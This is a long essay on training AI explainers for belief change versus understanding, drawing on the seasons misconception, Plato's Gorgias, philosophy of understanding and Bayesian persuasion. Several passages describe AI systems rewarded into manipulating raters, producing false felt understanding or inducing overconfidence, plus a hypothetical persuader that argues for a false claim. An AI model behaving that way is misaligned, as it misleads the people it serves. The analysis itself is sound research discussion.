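# Optimizing for Belief Change and Optimizing for Understanding in AI Explanation

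## Convincing someone and making something understood

A speaker can use the same words to persuade or to explain. Someone persuading wants the listener to become more confident of a claim, while someone explaining wants the listener to be able to say what an account means, what follows from it and why. Philosophers have argued about this difference since antiquity, and it now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Companies that train AI systems to explain things must decide what counts as a good explanation. They can count how many people end up agreeing or how many can then answer a new question. It is unclear how much the resulting systems would differ.

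### One paragraph, two systems

Take a person in Canada who thinks that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. The person asks an AI system about it and gets this reply:

> The Earth's axis leans about 23 degrees away from upright and points in the same direction all year. In June the northern end leans toward the Sun, so sunlight strikes the northern half of the planet most directly, and that half has summer. In December the northern end leans away, the light arrives at a slant, and the northern half has winter.

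Suppose that two systems send this same paragraph. One is a persuading system, built to make people agree with a claim chosen in advance, here that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. The other is a teaching system, built to make people able to answer questions they have not met before. Nothing in the text shows which system produced it. But if the learner wrote back "fine, I believe you", the persuading system would have met its objective, while the teaching system would still have to ask a question. And if the chosen claim had been the false one, that distance from the sun causes the seasons, the persuading system would have argued for that.

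The paragraph is sound. NOAA's *Why does Earth have Seasons?*, a school reading from the US ocean and weather agency, gives the same account and puts the Earth's tilt at 23.45 degrees. The learner's idea that distance causes the seasons is wrong but sensible, since the distance does change. NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* puts the Earth 91.4 million miles from the Sun at the nearest point and 94.5 million at the farthest. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so that gap of about 3 percent gives the Earth as a whole roughly 7 percent more sunlight at the nearest point than at the farthest. But the nearest point falls in January, in the middle of the Canadian winter. Science-Education-Research's *summer occurs when the Earth is nearest the Sun* makes a simpler objection, that the northern and southern hemispheres would have summer together if distance set the seasons.

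A misconception, as education researchers use the term, is a settled false idea that a learner brings to a subject. Among misconceptions about the seasons, this one is the one noted most often in the research literature, according to *How different variants of orbit diagrams influence students* (2010). In Annenberg Learner's *A Private Universe*, a film for teachers, high-school students and Ivy League graduates try to explain the seasons, and even the brightest students in the class hold false ideas that ordinary teaching has not changed.

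The seasons are a useful example because people can accept a correct statement about their cause and still misunderstand it. According to the online course provider FutureLearn, one misconception that comes up in sessions with students and the public is that the tilt matters because it brings the Earth considerably closer to the Sun. People who think this accept that the tilt matters, but they have fitted it into the old idea that distance causes the seasons. Even a writer correcting this mistake can easily make it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seasons are caused by Earth's distance from the sun*, which sets out to debunk its own title, says that "summer occurs in the hemisphere that's closer".

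### Three aims and how to check them

The persuading system has a *belief-change objective*, which is the aim of raising a listener's confidence in a claim the speaker has chosen (the *target claim*), whether or not it is true. To measure success, the learner rates how far they agree that the tilt causes the seasons, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. If the rating goes from 20 to 85, the system has done well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for policymakers, describes a similar method in most research on AI persuasion. Studies generally ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read a text or talk with a system. In one experiment the report cites, on trivia questions, people's beliefs about the correct answer moved by 17 percentage points after they talked with an AI system and by 9 points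 after they talked with another person. Such a change shows that something influenced the listener, but not whether the claim was true or how the listener understood the reasons.

An *accuracy objective* is the aim of making a listener's own beliefs correct across a range of questions, without singling out a target claim. To check whether an explanation has met it, we can ask listeners what they think causes the seasons, or in which month the Earth is nearest the Sun, and mark their answers against the facts. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a similar check for AI systems in general, in which people talk with a system about a topic and are then tested to see whether they have become better or worse at answering related questions. If they get systematically worse, the system may be misleading them, even if each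 of its statements would pass a fact-check. However, a learner who takes twenty facts on trust and remembers them will score as well on such a test as one who understands why they are true.

The teaching system has a *comprehension objective*, which is to enable a listener to say what an explanation implies and why, whether or not they accept it. This is tested with *transfer questions*, which the explanation did not answer directly. The paragraph about the tilt mentions only the northern half of the planet, so one could ask what season South Africa has in December. The answer is summer, which NOAA's reading illustrates by advising travelers to pack a swimsuit instead of skis.

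That question is a weak test, because a learner who believes that the tilt works by bringing one half of the planet nearer the Sun will also answer "summer", reasoning that the southern half must be nearer in December. A better test is to tell the learner that the whole Earth is about three million miles nearer the Sun in January than in July, and ask why Canada is still cold in January. The Earth is less than 8,000 miles across, so its tilt can bring one half nearer by a few thousand miles at most, which is negligible next to three million. A learner who explains the seasons by distance will have no answer, while one who has grasped that the angle of the light matters can answer at once. Another good question is where the noon Sun stands in a Canadian winter. NOAA derives from the tilt that the Sun's path lies farther south then, with the Sun rising in the southeast and setting in the southwest.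 Distance would not explain that shift. So the comprehension check depends heavily on whether the person writing the questions knows how people misunderstand the subject.

The wording of a question also determines which aim it tests. "What season does South Africa have in December?" asks what the learner believes. "If this paragraph is right, what season does South Africa have in December?" asks only what the account implies. A stubborn learner could answer every question of the second kind correctly and still say that distance causes the seasons. That learner has comprehension (knowing what a claim says and implies) without *acceptance* (taking it to be true). Historians of astronomy, similarly, can work out where an Earth-centred model puts Mars next spring without believing that the Earth stands still. The person on FutureLearn's list is the opposite case, acceptance without comprehension.

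### Plato's two kinds of persuasion

The distinction between being convinced and being taught is at least as old as Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). In this dialogue, Socrates asks Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of public speaking, what his art produces, and Gorgias answers that it produces persuasion. Socrates then asks whether someone who teaches also persuades, and Gorgias agrees. Someone who teaches arithmetic, for example, persuades the pupil of facts about odd and even numbers. So producing persuasion does not set rhetoric apart from other arts.

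Socrates next distinguishes having learned from having believed (454–455 in the standard page numbering). He argues that belief and knowledge must differ because a belief can be false, while there is no false knowledge. Yet people who have learned something have been persuaded just as much as people who merely believe it. Socrates concludes that there are two forms of persuasion, "one providing belief without knowledge, and the other sure knowledge". Another English translation of Plato's *Gorgias* words the distinction slightly differently but also calls the first form "belief without knowledge". Gorgias accepts that the rhetoric of law courts and public meetings is of this first form, which Lamb translates as "a producer of persuasion for belief, not for instruction".

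Socrates gives a practical reason for this. Questions of right and wrong are weighty, and an orator doesn't have time to teach them properly to a whole crowd, so he settles for belief. An AI tutor doesn't have these limits, because it talks with one person at a time, for as long as that person likes. If it still produces belief without knowledge, there must be another cause, most likely what its developers rewarded.

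Gorgias has a good reply, which he gives a little later as a boast. He has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them by rhetoric alone when the doctor could not. These patients ended up with a belief that was presumably true and did them good, but they knew no more medicine than before. Anyone who thinks belief without knowledge is always a poor result has to say what should have happened instead.

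Plato's distinction differs slightly from the one between the belief-change and comprehension objectives. His learner has also been persuaded, and has knowledge, which is always true. The comprehension objective requires less, since the listener need not accept the account and the account need not be correct. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about how understanding relates to knowledge and belief. But as Plato observed, the word "persuasion" covers two results in the listener, and seeing the listener nod is not enough to tell which one has occurred.

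### Where a language model gets an aim

The two systems in the example would in practice be *language models*, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what text the model produces in reply to a given text. Training sets these weights automatically. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. To predict text well, the model has to learn a good deal about subjects such as the seasons, and also about how advertisers, lawyers and preachers write.

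The second stage, post-training, turns this general predictor into an assistant. Part of it is further training on examples of good answers. Another part is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the *reward*, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two main varieties of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it depends on whether the answer is correct, such as whether it solves a mathematics problem or contains working code.

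*Instructions* are the other way to give a model an aim, and they don't change its weights. They are ordinary sentences that the user or the operator, the business that built a product on the model, gives the model when it is used. A few sentences can change the model's behavior a lot. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's model Claude should behave, says that Claude gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, and that an operator can switch this off, for instance to provide one-sided persuasive material for debate practice.

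A developer could produce the two systems by prompting or by reinforcement learning. With prompting, the developer could tell one copy of a model to convince the user that Earth's tilt causes the seasons, and tell another copy to make sure the user can work out the consequences. With reinforcement learning, the developer could reward one model based on the rise in the learner's agreement rating and the other based on the number of transfer questions the learner then answers correctly. An accuracy objective would need a third reward, based on the test of the learner's own beliefs. One can write all three rewards as formulas.

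Researchers usually define persuasion by what the speaker intends. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of how persuasive models are in everyday conversation, defines it as communication "intended to shift beliefs, opinions, or attitudes". *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasion is not coercive and works through symbols, typically language. Read literally, the first definition includes every teacher who hopes a pupil will stop believing in the distance theory, so it counts teaching as persuasion, as Socrates got Gorgias to concede. It is also unclear whether a large language model (LLM) intends anything. One can avoid that question by defining a model's aim as whatever it is instructed or rewarded to do. The developer's choice of reward can be looked up without knowing what goes on inside the model. But a model may learn something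 other than what its developer meant to reward, and then the stated aim is a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Why developers would like to separate the two

Developers want models that explain well, but they are wary, at least in their published statements, of models that are very good at changing minds. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, commits it to not allowing the models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Anthropic writes that AI systems can "radically empower human thought and understanding" and that people can use the same capability to degrade how humans form their beliefs. Neither company can simply train its models to leave people's beliefs alone, because a tutor that changed no beliefs would be useless. The *International AI Safety Report* tells policymakers that measures to limit the harm from manipulation will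 likely curtail beneficial uses too, including education. It also reports that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Some people hope AI systems can explain things without persuading. Forethought's essay on epistemics uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" to compare how good an AI system is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading them of anything at all. The essay calls for the first ability to be high relative to the second. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* makes a related argument for limiting the most dangerous capabilities while actively speeding up helpful ones, including rapid education and tuition. Asymmetric persuasion is close to an accuracy objective, since its goal is for people to end up with true beliefs. Training for comprehension would go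 further by removing belief from the reward, so that the model earned nothing extra for persuading someone.

Forethought's essay on epistemics observes that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. An agreement rating takes seconds to collect, but writing a decent set of transfer questions requires someone who knows the subject and its misconceptions. Developers already collect large amounts of user approval data, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating the people who give it.

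The harder doubt is that explaining and persuading may require the same skills. To help the Canadian learner, a tutor has to identify the distance idea as the problem, guess which fact will dislodge it, and notice when the learner is only being polite. A good salesman does all of this too. If the skills are the same, a model trained to be excellent at producing comprehension might need only a one-line instruction to become an excellent persuader, and taking belief out of the reward would have achieved less than it seemed to. Nobody can yet say how much the skills overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* still lists even a narrower question, whether AI systems are as good at inducing false beliefs as true ones, among the gaps in the evidence.

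## What understanding is and how it differs from belief

Lamb's *Gorgias* translates *epistēmē* as "sure knowledge", but several scholars of ancient philosophy now think "understanding" would be a better translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), their reason is that knowledge, in the modern sense, can be easy to acquire and isolated. Someone can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, with no idea what rain is or why it falls. For Plato, a person with *epistēmē* had a systematic grasp of a subject. On this reading, Socrates was already saying that a teacher produces understanding.

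### How the parts depend on one another

To believe something is to accept it as true. If a fire officer tells a woman that faulty wiring burned down her house, she can believe it simply by taking the officer's word. Most philosophers who write about understanding think it requires something more, a grasp of how the things involved depend on one another. If she sees how the wire overheated and ignited the dry timber behind it, she can answer questions the officer never addressed, such as whether the house would have burned if she had switched off the power before leaving.

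According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Grimm compares this grasp to a "mobile" map. The map shows which things affect which, and a person who has taken it in can change one part and see how the rest would shift. For the seasons, the map would run from the tilt of the Earth's axis to the angle of the sunlight to the warmth of the ground. If the tilt were zero, the noon Sun would stand at the same height all year in any given place, and the familiar seasons would vanish. The Earth's changing distance from the Sun would still cause a faint variation, but both hemispheres would have it at the same time. Someone who has only memorized "the tilt causes the seasons" can't work out any of this from that sentence.

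In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) argues that understanding is an ability, not an experience, and that people show it by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. For him, explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and it is deeper the more of these questions a person can answer and the more varied they are. Transfer questions directly test understanding in this sense, and so does asking learners to explain the account in their own words, provided they have not just memorized someone else's explanation.

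Some philosophers doubt that this ability is special. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", and Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires the ability to notice when it changes. If they are right, understanding is a rich kind of knowledge rather than a separate achievement, though the examiner would still ask the same questions to test for it.

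### Does understanding require truth, or belief?

On the traditional view, understanding is a kind of knowledge, usually knowledge of causes. Grimm (2006) defends a version of this view in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*. Philosophers usually analyze knowledge as true belief held on good grounds, plus some condition to rule out lucky guesses. The traditional view therefore requires all of these for understanding too, and critics have disputed each requirement.

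Truth is the most widely defended requirement for understanding. *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief* (Carter and Gordon, 2017) observes that philosophers often think understanding a subject requires truth, whereas a delusion can be coherent without it. A conspiracy theory, for example, can have an answer for every what-if question and still be false. Jonathan Kvanvig keeps the truth requirement for understanding a subject. Catherine Elgin relaxes it and holds that understanding does not need exact truth, which seems hard to deny if the simplified models in science textbooks give anyone any understanding.

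Kvanvig places fewer conditions on where understanding comes from. He imagines someone reading a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, where the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the subject. Grimm and others find it implausible that anyone could gain understanding through sheer luck, or from a story meant to deceive that happened to be right. This disagreement bears on the learner in Canada who received the paragraph about the Earth's tilt from the persuading system. The learner was lucky that the target claim was true, because the system would have argued just as readily for the distance theory. Grimm might therefore deny that the learner really understands the seasons. Measuring understanding by tests means siding with Kvanvig in practice, because this learner would answer every transfer question exactly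 as the teaching system's pupil does.

The belief requirement matters most here, because a comprehension objective leaves belief out. In *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, Finnur Dellsén argues that understanding requires neither belief nor good grounds for it. In one of his examples, a retired mechanic named Bernie has read in the newspaper that a con man is coming to town and that nobody should believe anything he says. The con man's car breaks down outside Bernie's house, and the con man describes how it behaved. His description happens to be accurate, and Bernie correctly works out from it that the timing belt has broken. Bernie has no good grounds for believing this, given his source, yet he seems to understand what is wrong with the car. Dellsén adds that Bernie would understand it just as well if he had not believed the description and had only used it as a premise for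 the diagnosis.

Dellsén's clearest case is Carrie, a leading string theorist in a world where string theory is true. She uses the theory to explain physical phenomena as well as anyone alive, but she has doubts about its methods and does not feel that it is even approximately true. Dellsén thinks she clearly understands the structure of her world. Instead of believing the theory, she has a policy of treating it as given while she works, like a defense lawyer who treats her client as innocent without feeling that he is. Dellsén, following the philosopher L. J. Cohen, calls this attitude "acceptance". "Treating as given" is a safer name, because "acceptance" can also mean taking a claim to be true, which Carrie does not do.

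Park (2018), in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?*, replies that this view has two problems. If understanding doesn't involve belief, we can infer nothing about the world from what we understand. The view also leads to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", because a disbelieving Bernie would have to tell the con man that the belt has broken and that he doesn't believe it has. The first problem seems real in practice, since a driver who understood the diagnosis but didn't believe it would have no reason to buy a new belt. But this is a reason to want belief as well as understanding, and it doesn't show that Bernie's reasoning about the engine is defective.

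Dellsén still requires the account to be approximately true. The comprehension objective requires only that people understand an account, whether or not it is true, and all of these philosophers mean more than that by understanding the world.

### Four people

A historian of science can understand phlogiston theory thoroughly and think it false. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold no more of it. The historian can work out that, on this theory, a living plant left in the jar for some days should draw the phlogiston back out, so that a candle would burn there again. (It does, because the plant produces oxygen.) She understands the theory, but she doesn't understand burning *by means of* it, and on Dellsén's view nobody could, because there is no phlogiston.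 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Greco's distinction between the thing someone understands and the representation through which they understand it. A map of Manhattan normally helps people understand Manhattan, but a person can also study the map itself, as the historian studies phlogiston theory.

A person can believe something true without understanding it. Someone may sincerely believe that the Moon's gravity causes the tides but be unable to explain why most coasts have two high tides a day when the Moon passes overhead only once. (The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the center, and the center more strongly than the far side, so the water bulges on both sides.) Many philosophers would still say that he knows the Moon causes the tides, if he learned it from a good teacher. Alison Hills argues similarly that someone can accept on another person's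 word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how that reason supports giving.

The definition applies less neatly to a student who learns that a gas consists of particles that take up no room and never attract one another. From these two false statements, she can work out that squeezing air into half the space at the same temperature will double its pressure, which is very nearly right for ordinary air. She can also work out that no gas will ever turn into a liquid, however cold it gets, but air liquefies at about minus 190 degrees Celsius. She understands the model completely and real gases partly. Elgin's relaxed requirement and Ylikoski's idea of degrees both fit her better than a strict requirement does. An examiner who asks only what the model implies will give her full marks without discovering whether she knows where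 it stops working, which a tutor with an accuracy objective would have to tell her.

The last person takes a cholesterol drug and avoids grapefruit juice because she trusts her pharmacist, who told her not to combine them. She can't say whether it would be safe to have the juice at breakfast and the pill at bedtime. Grapefruit disables an enzyme in the gut that breaks down certain drugs, and the effect can last a day or more, so the gap wouldn't help much. Unlike the man with the tides, she may know that she doesn't understand the reasons, and her trust is sensible. Like Gorgias's patients, she is better off for believing what she can't explain, but she would do as badly as the man with the tides on transfer questions.

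Some philosophers doubt that telling people things can ever give them understanding, because each person has to see the connections first hand, or because understanding is a skill, and skills can't be passed on by telling. Others reply that it sometimes can. If a friend who is late for a meeting says "traffic", that one word seems enough, presumably because the listener already knows how traffic delays people and only needed to learn that there was some. The pharmacist's customer lacks the connections as well as the facts, so an explanation for her has to be longer, and the pharmacist needs to find out what she already knows.

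### Feeling that one understands

None of the four cases depended on how the person felt. People also have a *felt understanding*, a sense of having got it, which Ylikoski thinks is fallible but useful because it helps them judge when to stop looking for more information. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt goes further and argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Linda Zagzebski disagrees that it isn't necessary. In a passage that Grimm quotes, she holds that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Even if she is right, the feeling could still be a poor guide, because people might have it when they understand nothing.

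People often think they understand how things work better than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. In the version that Ylikoski describes, participants rated their initial understanding again after each of these steps. Their ratings fell strongly, and many were surprised by how little they knew.

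Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49 standard deviations, calculated from two of the original studies. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical person's rating after explaining would be lower than about 69 percent of the ratings people gave before. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that people overestimate their ability to explain a mechanism more than their ability to recall a movie or make an international phone call.

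Keil suggests that people overestimate their understanding because they rarely have to explain how things work, so they seldom discover that they can't. He also suggests that they mistake one level of understanding for a deeper one. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car, for example, may feel that they know how brakes do it. The wording of a survey can encourage this mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, so someone who only knows which button to press can honestly answer yes to "do you understand how this works?"

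Recent studies of text written by language models have mostly measured whether readers feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show why an AI system had made its predictions, with and without an explanation written by a model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 on the rating scale and perceived trust by 0.26. More educated participants gained slightly more in perceived understanding than the others, but more than twice as much in perceived trust. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers compared research summaries with a model's simplified versions and favored the simplified ones for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. Both results could reflect real comprehension, but a fluent system built to persuade might have received the same ratings.

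Studies that also test people have mixed results. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) had 50 people without medical training read six summaries of medical evidence. Experts wrote three of them. For the other three, participants first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and a model then wrote a summary tailored to each participant. Participants scored higher on comprehension with the personalized summaries and also rated them higher in quality. The expert summaries always came first, so practice may have helped, though the researchers found no steady improvement within either half. It is also hard to separate the effect of the personalized summaries from the effect of asking questions. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Guo and colleagues (2025), in which readers rated model-written and human-written summaries similarly but understood the model-written ones less well.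 If both results hold up, ratings reflected differences in comprehension in one setting but not in the other.

The gap can be wider when people are trying to understand the AI system itself. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had received explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for a model's answers, and participants rated whether each helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the model's reasoning traces, which it writes out before answering, as least helpful, with 56.5 percent of responses favorable. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model had produced afterwards, independently of that reasoning, even though these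 could not show how the model had reached its answer. People also became worse at spotting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. A developer who used clarity ratings as a reward would partly be rewarding explanations that give people a false sense of understanding and make wrong answers harder to spot.

### What explaining does to belief

Asking people to explain something exposes false confidence in their understanding, and it can also change what they believe. Handley-Miner and Young (2024), in *Does the process of explaining affect one's beliefs?*, showed people 30 headlines about scientific findings. For each headline, participants explained the finding, wrote down any thoughts about it, or retyped the headline before rating how likely it was to be true. In a second study, participants had also rated the headlines a week earlier, and a third study added a condition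 in which people only read them. Across the three studies, with 476 participants and 17,580 observations, people rated a claim as more likely to be true after trying to explain it than in any of the control conditions. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so the effect may be small.

Even a small effect is a problem for anyone who wants to teach without persuading. Teachers commonly ask learners to explain an idea in their own words, which is a good test of comprehension, but this evidence suggests that doing so also makes the idea more believable. Thinking of a reason why the headline might be true was apparently enough to make participants believe it more, even if they learned nothing new about whether it was true.

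Explaining does not always raise confidence, however. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how political policies would work, and afterwards the participants felt they understood the policies less and held more moderate attitudes. Listing reasons for their preferences did not have these effects, according to the abstract, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. The two findings may differ because people can usually think of a plausible reason why a headline might be true, which raises their belief, but soon get stuck when explaining step by step how a policy works, which lowers it. Neither experiment tested this directly, but if it is right, the effect of a comprehension exercise on belief depends on how demanding the exercise is.

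Explanations can also change beliefs beyond the claim at issue. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people a general rule, such as that worried people find it hard to concentrate, a fact about a particular case, and a new fact that contradicted what the first two implied. Participants could resolve the contradiction by rejecting the fact about the case ("perhaps he isn't worried") or by changing the rule ("some people cope well with worry"). When 62 participants wrote their own explanations, 83 percent of the classifiable ones changed the rule. When 60 others received an explanation and said how they would revise their beliefs, the share was 86 percent. A third experiment, with another 60 people, replaced each rule with several specific statements. Participants then changed more than consistency required in 67 percent of cases. In the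 simplest problems, where one change would have been enough, they made 2.14 on average.

These experiments show that people who accept an explanation tend to revise general rules, which changes what they expect in cases nobody mentioned. A teacher wants this when the explanation is right. It also means that an agreement rating on one target claim can miss much of how a person's beliefs have changed. The experiments can't show that people seek explanations unprompted, because the researchers either asked for explanations or supplied them. Participants were also meant to accept the new fact, and in the second experiment they were told that the explanation came from a trustworthy source.

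A person can understand an account without believing it, as some students understand evolution but reject it. Still, a speaker may not be able to change a person's understanding without also changing their beliefs. If explaining an account usually makes it somewhat more believable, then training a system for comprehension would also weakly train it to persuade people of whatever it explains, including false accounts. A developer could measure this effect by having the system explain phlogiston theory to people who have never heard of it, without saying whether it is true. The developer would then record how well they answer transfer questions and how many come to believe the theory.

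## The aims written as quantities to maximize

To reward a model for one of the three aims, a developer has to write that aim as a formula. The developer can also use the formulas to work out when two of the aims agree and how far each can succeed with a listener who reasons well.

### Three formulas

If a learner is 80 percent sure that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, we can write that confidence as a probability of 0.8. Let *m* be the message, and let P(x | m) be the probability that the listener gives to some statement x after receiving it. If *c* is the target claim, then:

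belief change = P(c | m)

Strictly, the aim is to *raise* the listener's confidence, so we should subtract the probability the listener gave c before the message. The message can't change that probability, so the same message is best whether or not we subtract it.

Measuring accuracy requires a list of questions, numbered 1 to n. Let t₁ be the true answer to the first question, t₂ the true answer to the second, and so on. The developer gives each question a weight (w₁, w₂ and so on) based on how much they think it matters, and the weights add up to 1.

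accuracy = w₁ P(t₁ | m) + w₂ P(t₂ | m) + … + wₙ P(tₙ | m)

The sum for comprehension is the same, with two changes. It replaces the true answers with a₁, a₂ and so on, the answers that the account *implies*, whether or not they are true. It also replaces P with Q, where Q(a₁ | m) is the probability that the listener assigns to a₁ when asked what follows if the account is right.

comprehension = w₁ Q(a₁ | m) + w₂ Q(a₂ | m) + … + wₙ Q(aₙ | m)

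The stubborn learner, who follows the tilt account but rejects it, can score 1 on comprehension, the maximum, with a belief-change score near 0.

Belief change and accuracy coincide when the target claim c is true and is the only thing the listener is asked about. The single question then has a weight of 1, and the accuracy formula reduces to P(c | m). Both conditions are needed. If c is false and is still the only question, accuracy equals 1 − P(c | m), so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If c is true but the list contains other questions, a speaker can increase belief in c while making the listener's other answers less accurate. For example, telling the Canadian learner that the tilt swings the northern half of the planet millions of miles nearer the Sun in June might well increase belief in the tilt but make the learner's answers about distance worse.

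The accuracy formula follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's measure of "veritistic value", as described in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011). If Mary gives a probability of 0.8 to rain tomorrow and it does rain, her belief has a value of 0.8. For a group, Goldman takes the average. In his example, four people start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 for something true, and end with 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. The average rises from 0.55 to 0.75, although the third person is now much further from the truth. A developer who averages over thousands of users would not notice the users whose beliefs became less accurate.

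A formula like this also rewards overconfidence. Suppose the evidence makes rain 70 percent likely. A speaker who leaves the listener at 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but one who leaves the listener certain of rain can expect 0.70. A model trained on this reward would learn to make people surer than the evidence allows. Scoring the logarithm of each probability removes this incentive, because the penalty for certainty in a wrong answer is then unlimited and the expected score is highest at exactly 0.7.

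Another difficulty is that someone has to know the true answers. Olsson replies that we can often judge a practice without knowing them. If a meteorologist friend is equally reliable in wet and dry weather, asking her is a good idea whatever the weather turns out to be. His exception is a friend who always predicts rain, and so is always right on wet days and always wrong on dry ones. A system that persuades people of a fixed claim is like that friend, so evaluating it means averaging its performance when the claim is true and when it is false, weighted by the probability of each. The comprehension formula avoids the problem because the examiner only has to know what the account implies.

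### Two messages about the seasons

Suppose message A tells the learner that astronomers agree that the tilt causes the seasons, while message B explains how the tilt changes the angle of sunlight and why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that after message A the learner gives the claim a probability of 0.90, but gives the right answers to transfer questions about the tilt account an average probability of only 0.40. After message B, the figures are 0.80 and 0.75. Agreement could easily be lower after B, because an explanation gives the learner more to doubt than a report that experts agree.

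A system with the belief-change objective would send message A (0.90 versus 0.80), and one with the comprehension objective would send message B (0.75 versus 0.40).

The accuracy objective could favor either message, depending on how the questions are weighted. This comparison assumes that the learner answers transfer questions the same way whether asked for their own view or for what the account implies. If the claim is one of ten equally weighted questions, message A scores 0.45 and message B about 0.76. Message A scores higher only if the claim carries more than seven-ninths of the weight. If the claim carries all the weight, the accuracy objective is the same as the belief-change objective.

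Accuracy and comprehension usually agree in this example because the tilt account is true. A learner who read a clear explanation of the false distance theory could score well on comprehension, and would lose accuracy only by believing the theory.

### Persuading a rational judge

To work out how a message changes the listener's probabilities, economists and cognitive scientists often assume that the listener follows Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the new probability of a claim is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the message if the claim is true, then divided by the overall probability of the message. For example, a message that is twice as likely when the claim is true as it is overall doubles the claim's probability.

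*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can manipulate even a listener who reasons like this and knows what the speaker wants. Its example is a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and then must report the result honestly.

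The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the guilty 30 percent if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an incriminating result is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

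| | No investigation | Most persuasive investigation | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants convicted | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Average probability the judge gives to guilt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average probability the judge gives to the truth | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The judge is right 70 percent of the time with or without the persuasive investigation, but with it she convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. The accuracy score in the last row still rises from 0.58 to 0.70, because she is now certain that 40 of the defendants are innocent. She would have acquitted those 40 anyway. A speaker who only wants to persuade can therefore raise a listener's accuracy score without increasing how often the listener decides correctly.

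The persuasive investigation doesn't change the average probability of guilt. Afterward, the judge's probability is 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the other 40 percent, which averages 0.3, the same as before. This holds for any investigation and any listener who follows Bayes' rule. The chance of receiving a message, multiplied by the probability the listener would then give to the claim, is the chance that the message arrives and the claim is true. Adding these products over all possible messages gives the listener's original probability that the claim is true. Intuitively, if the judge expected the investigation to leave her more suspicious on average, she should already be more suspicious.

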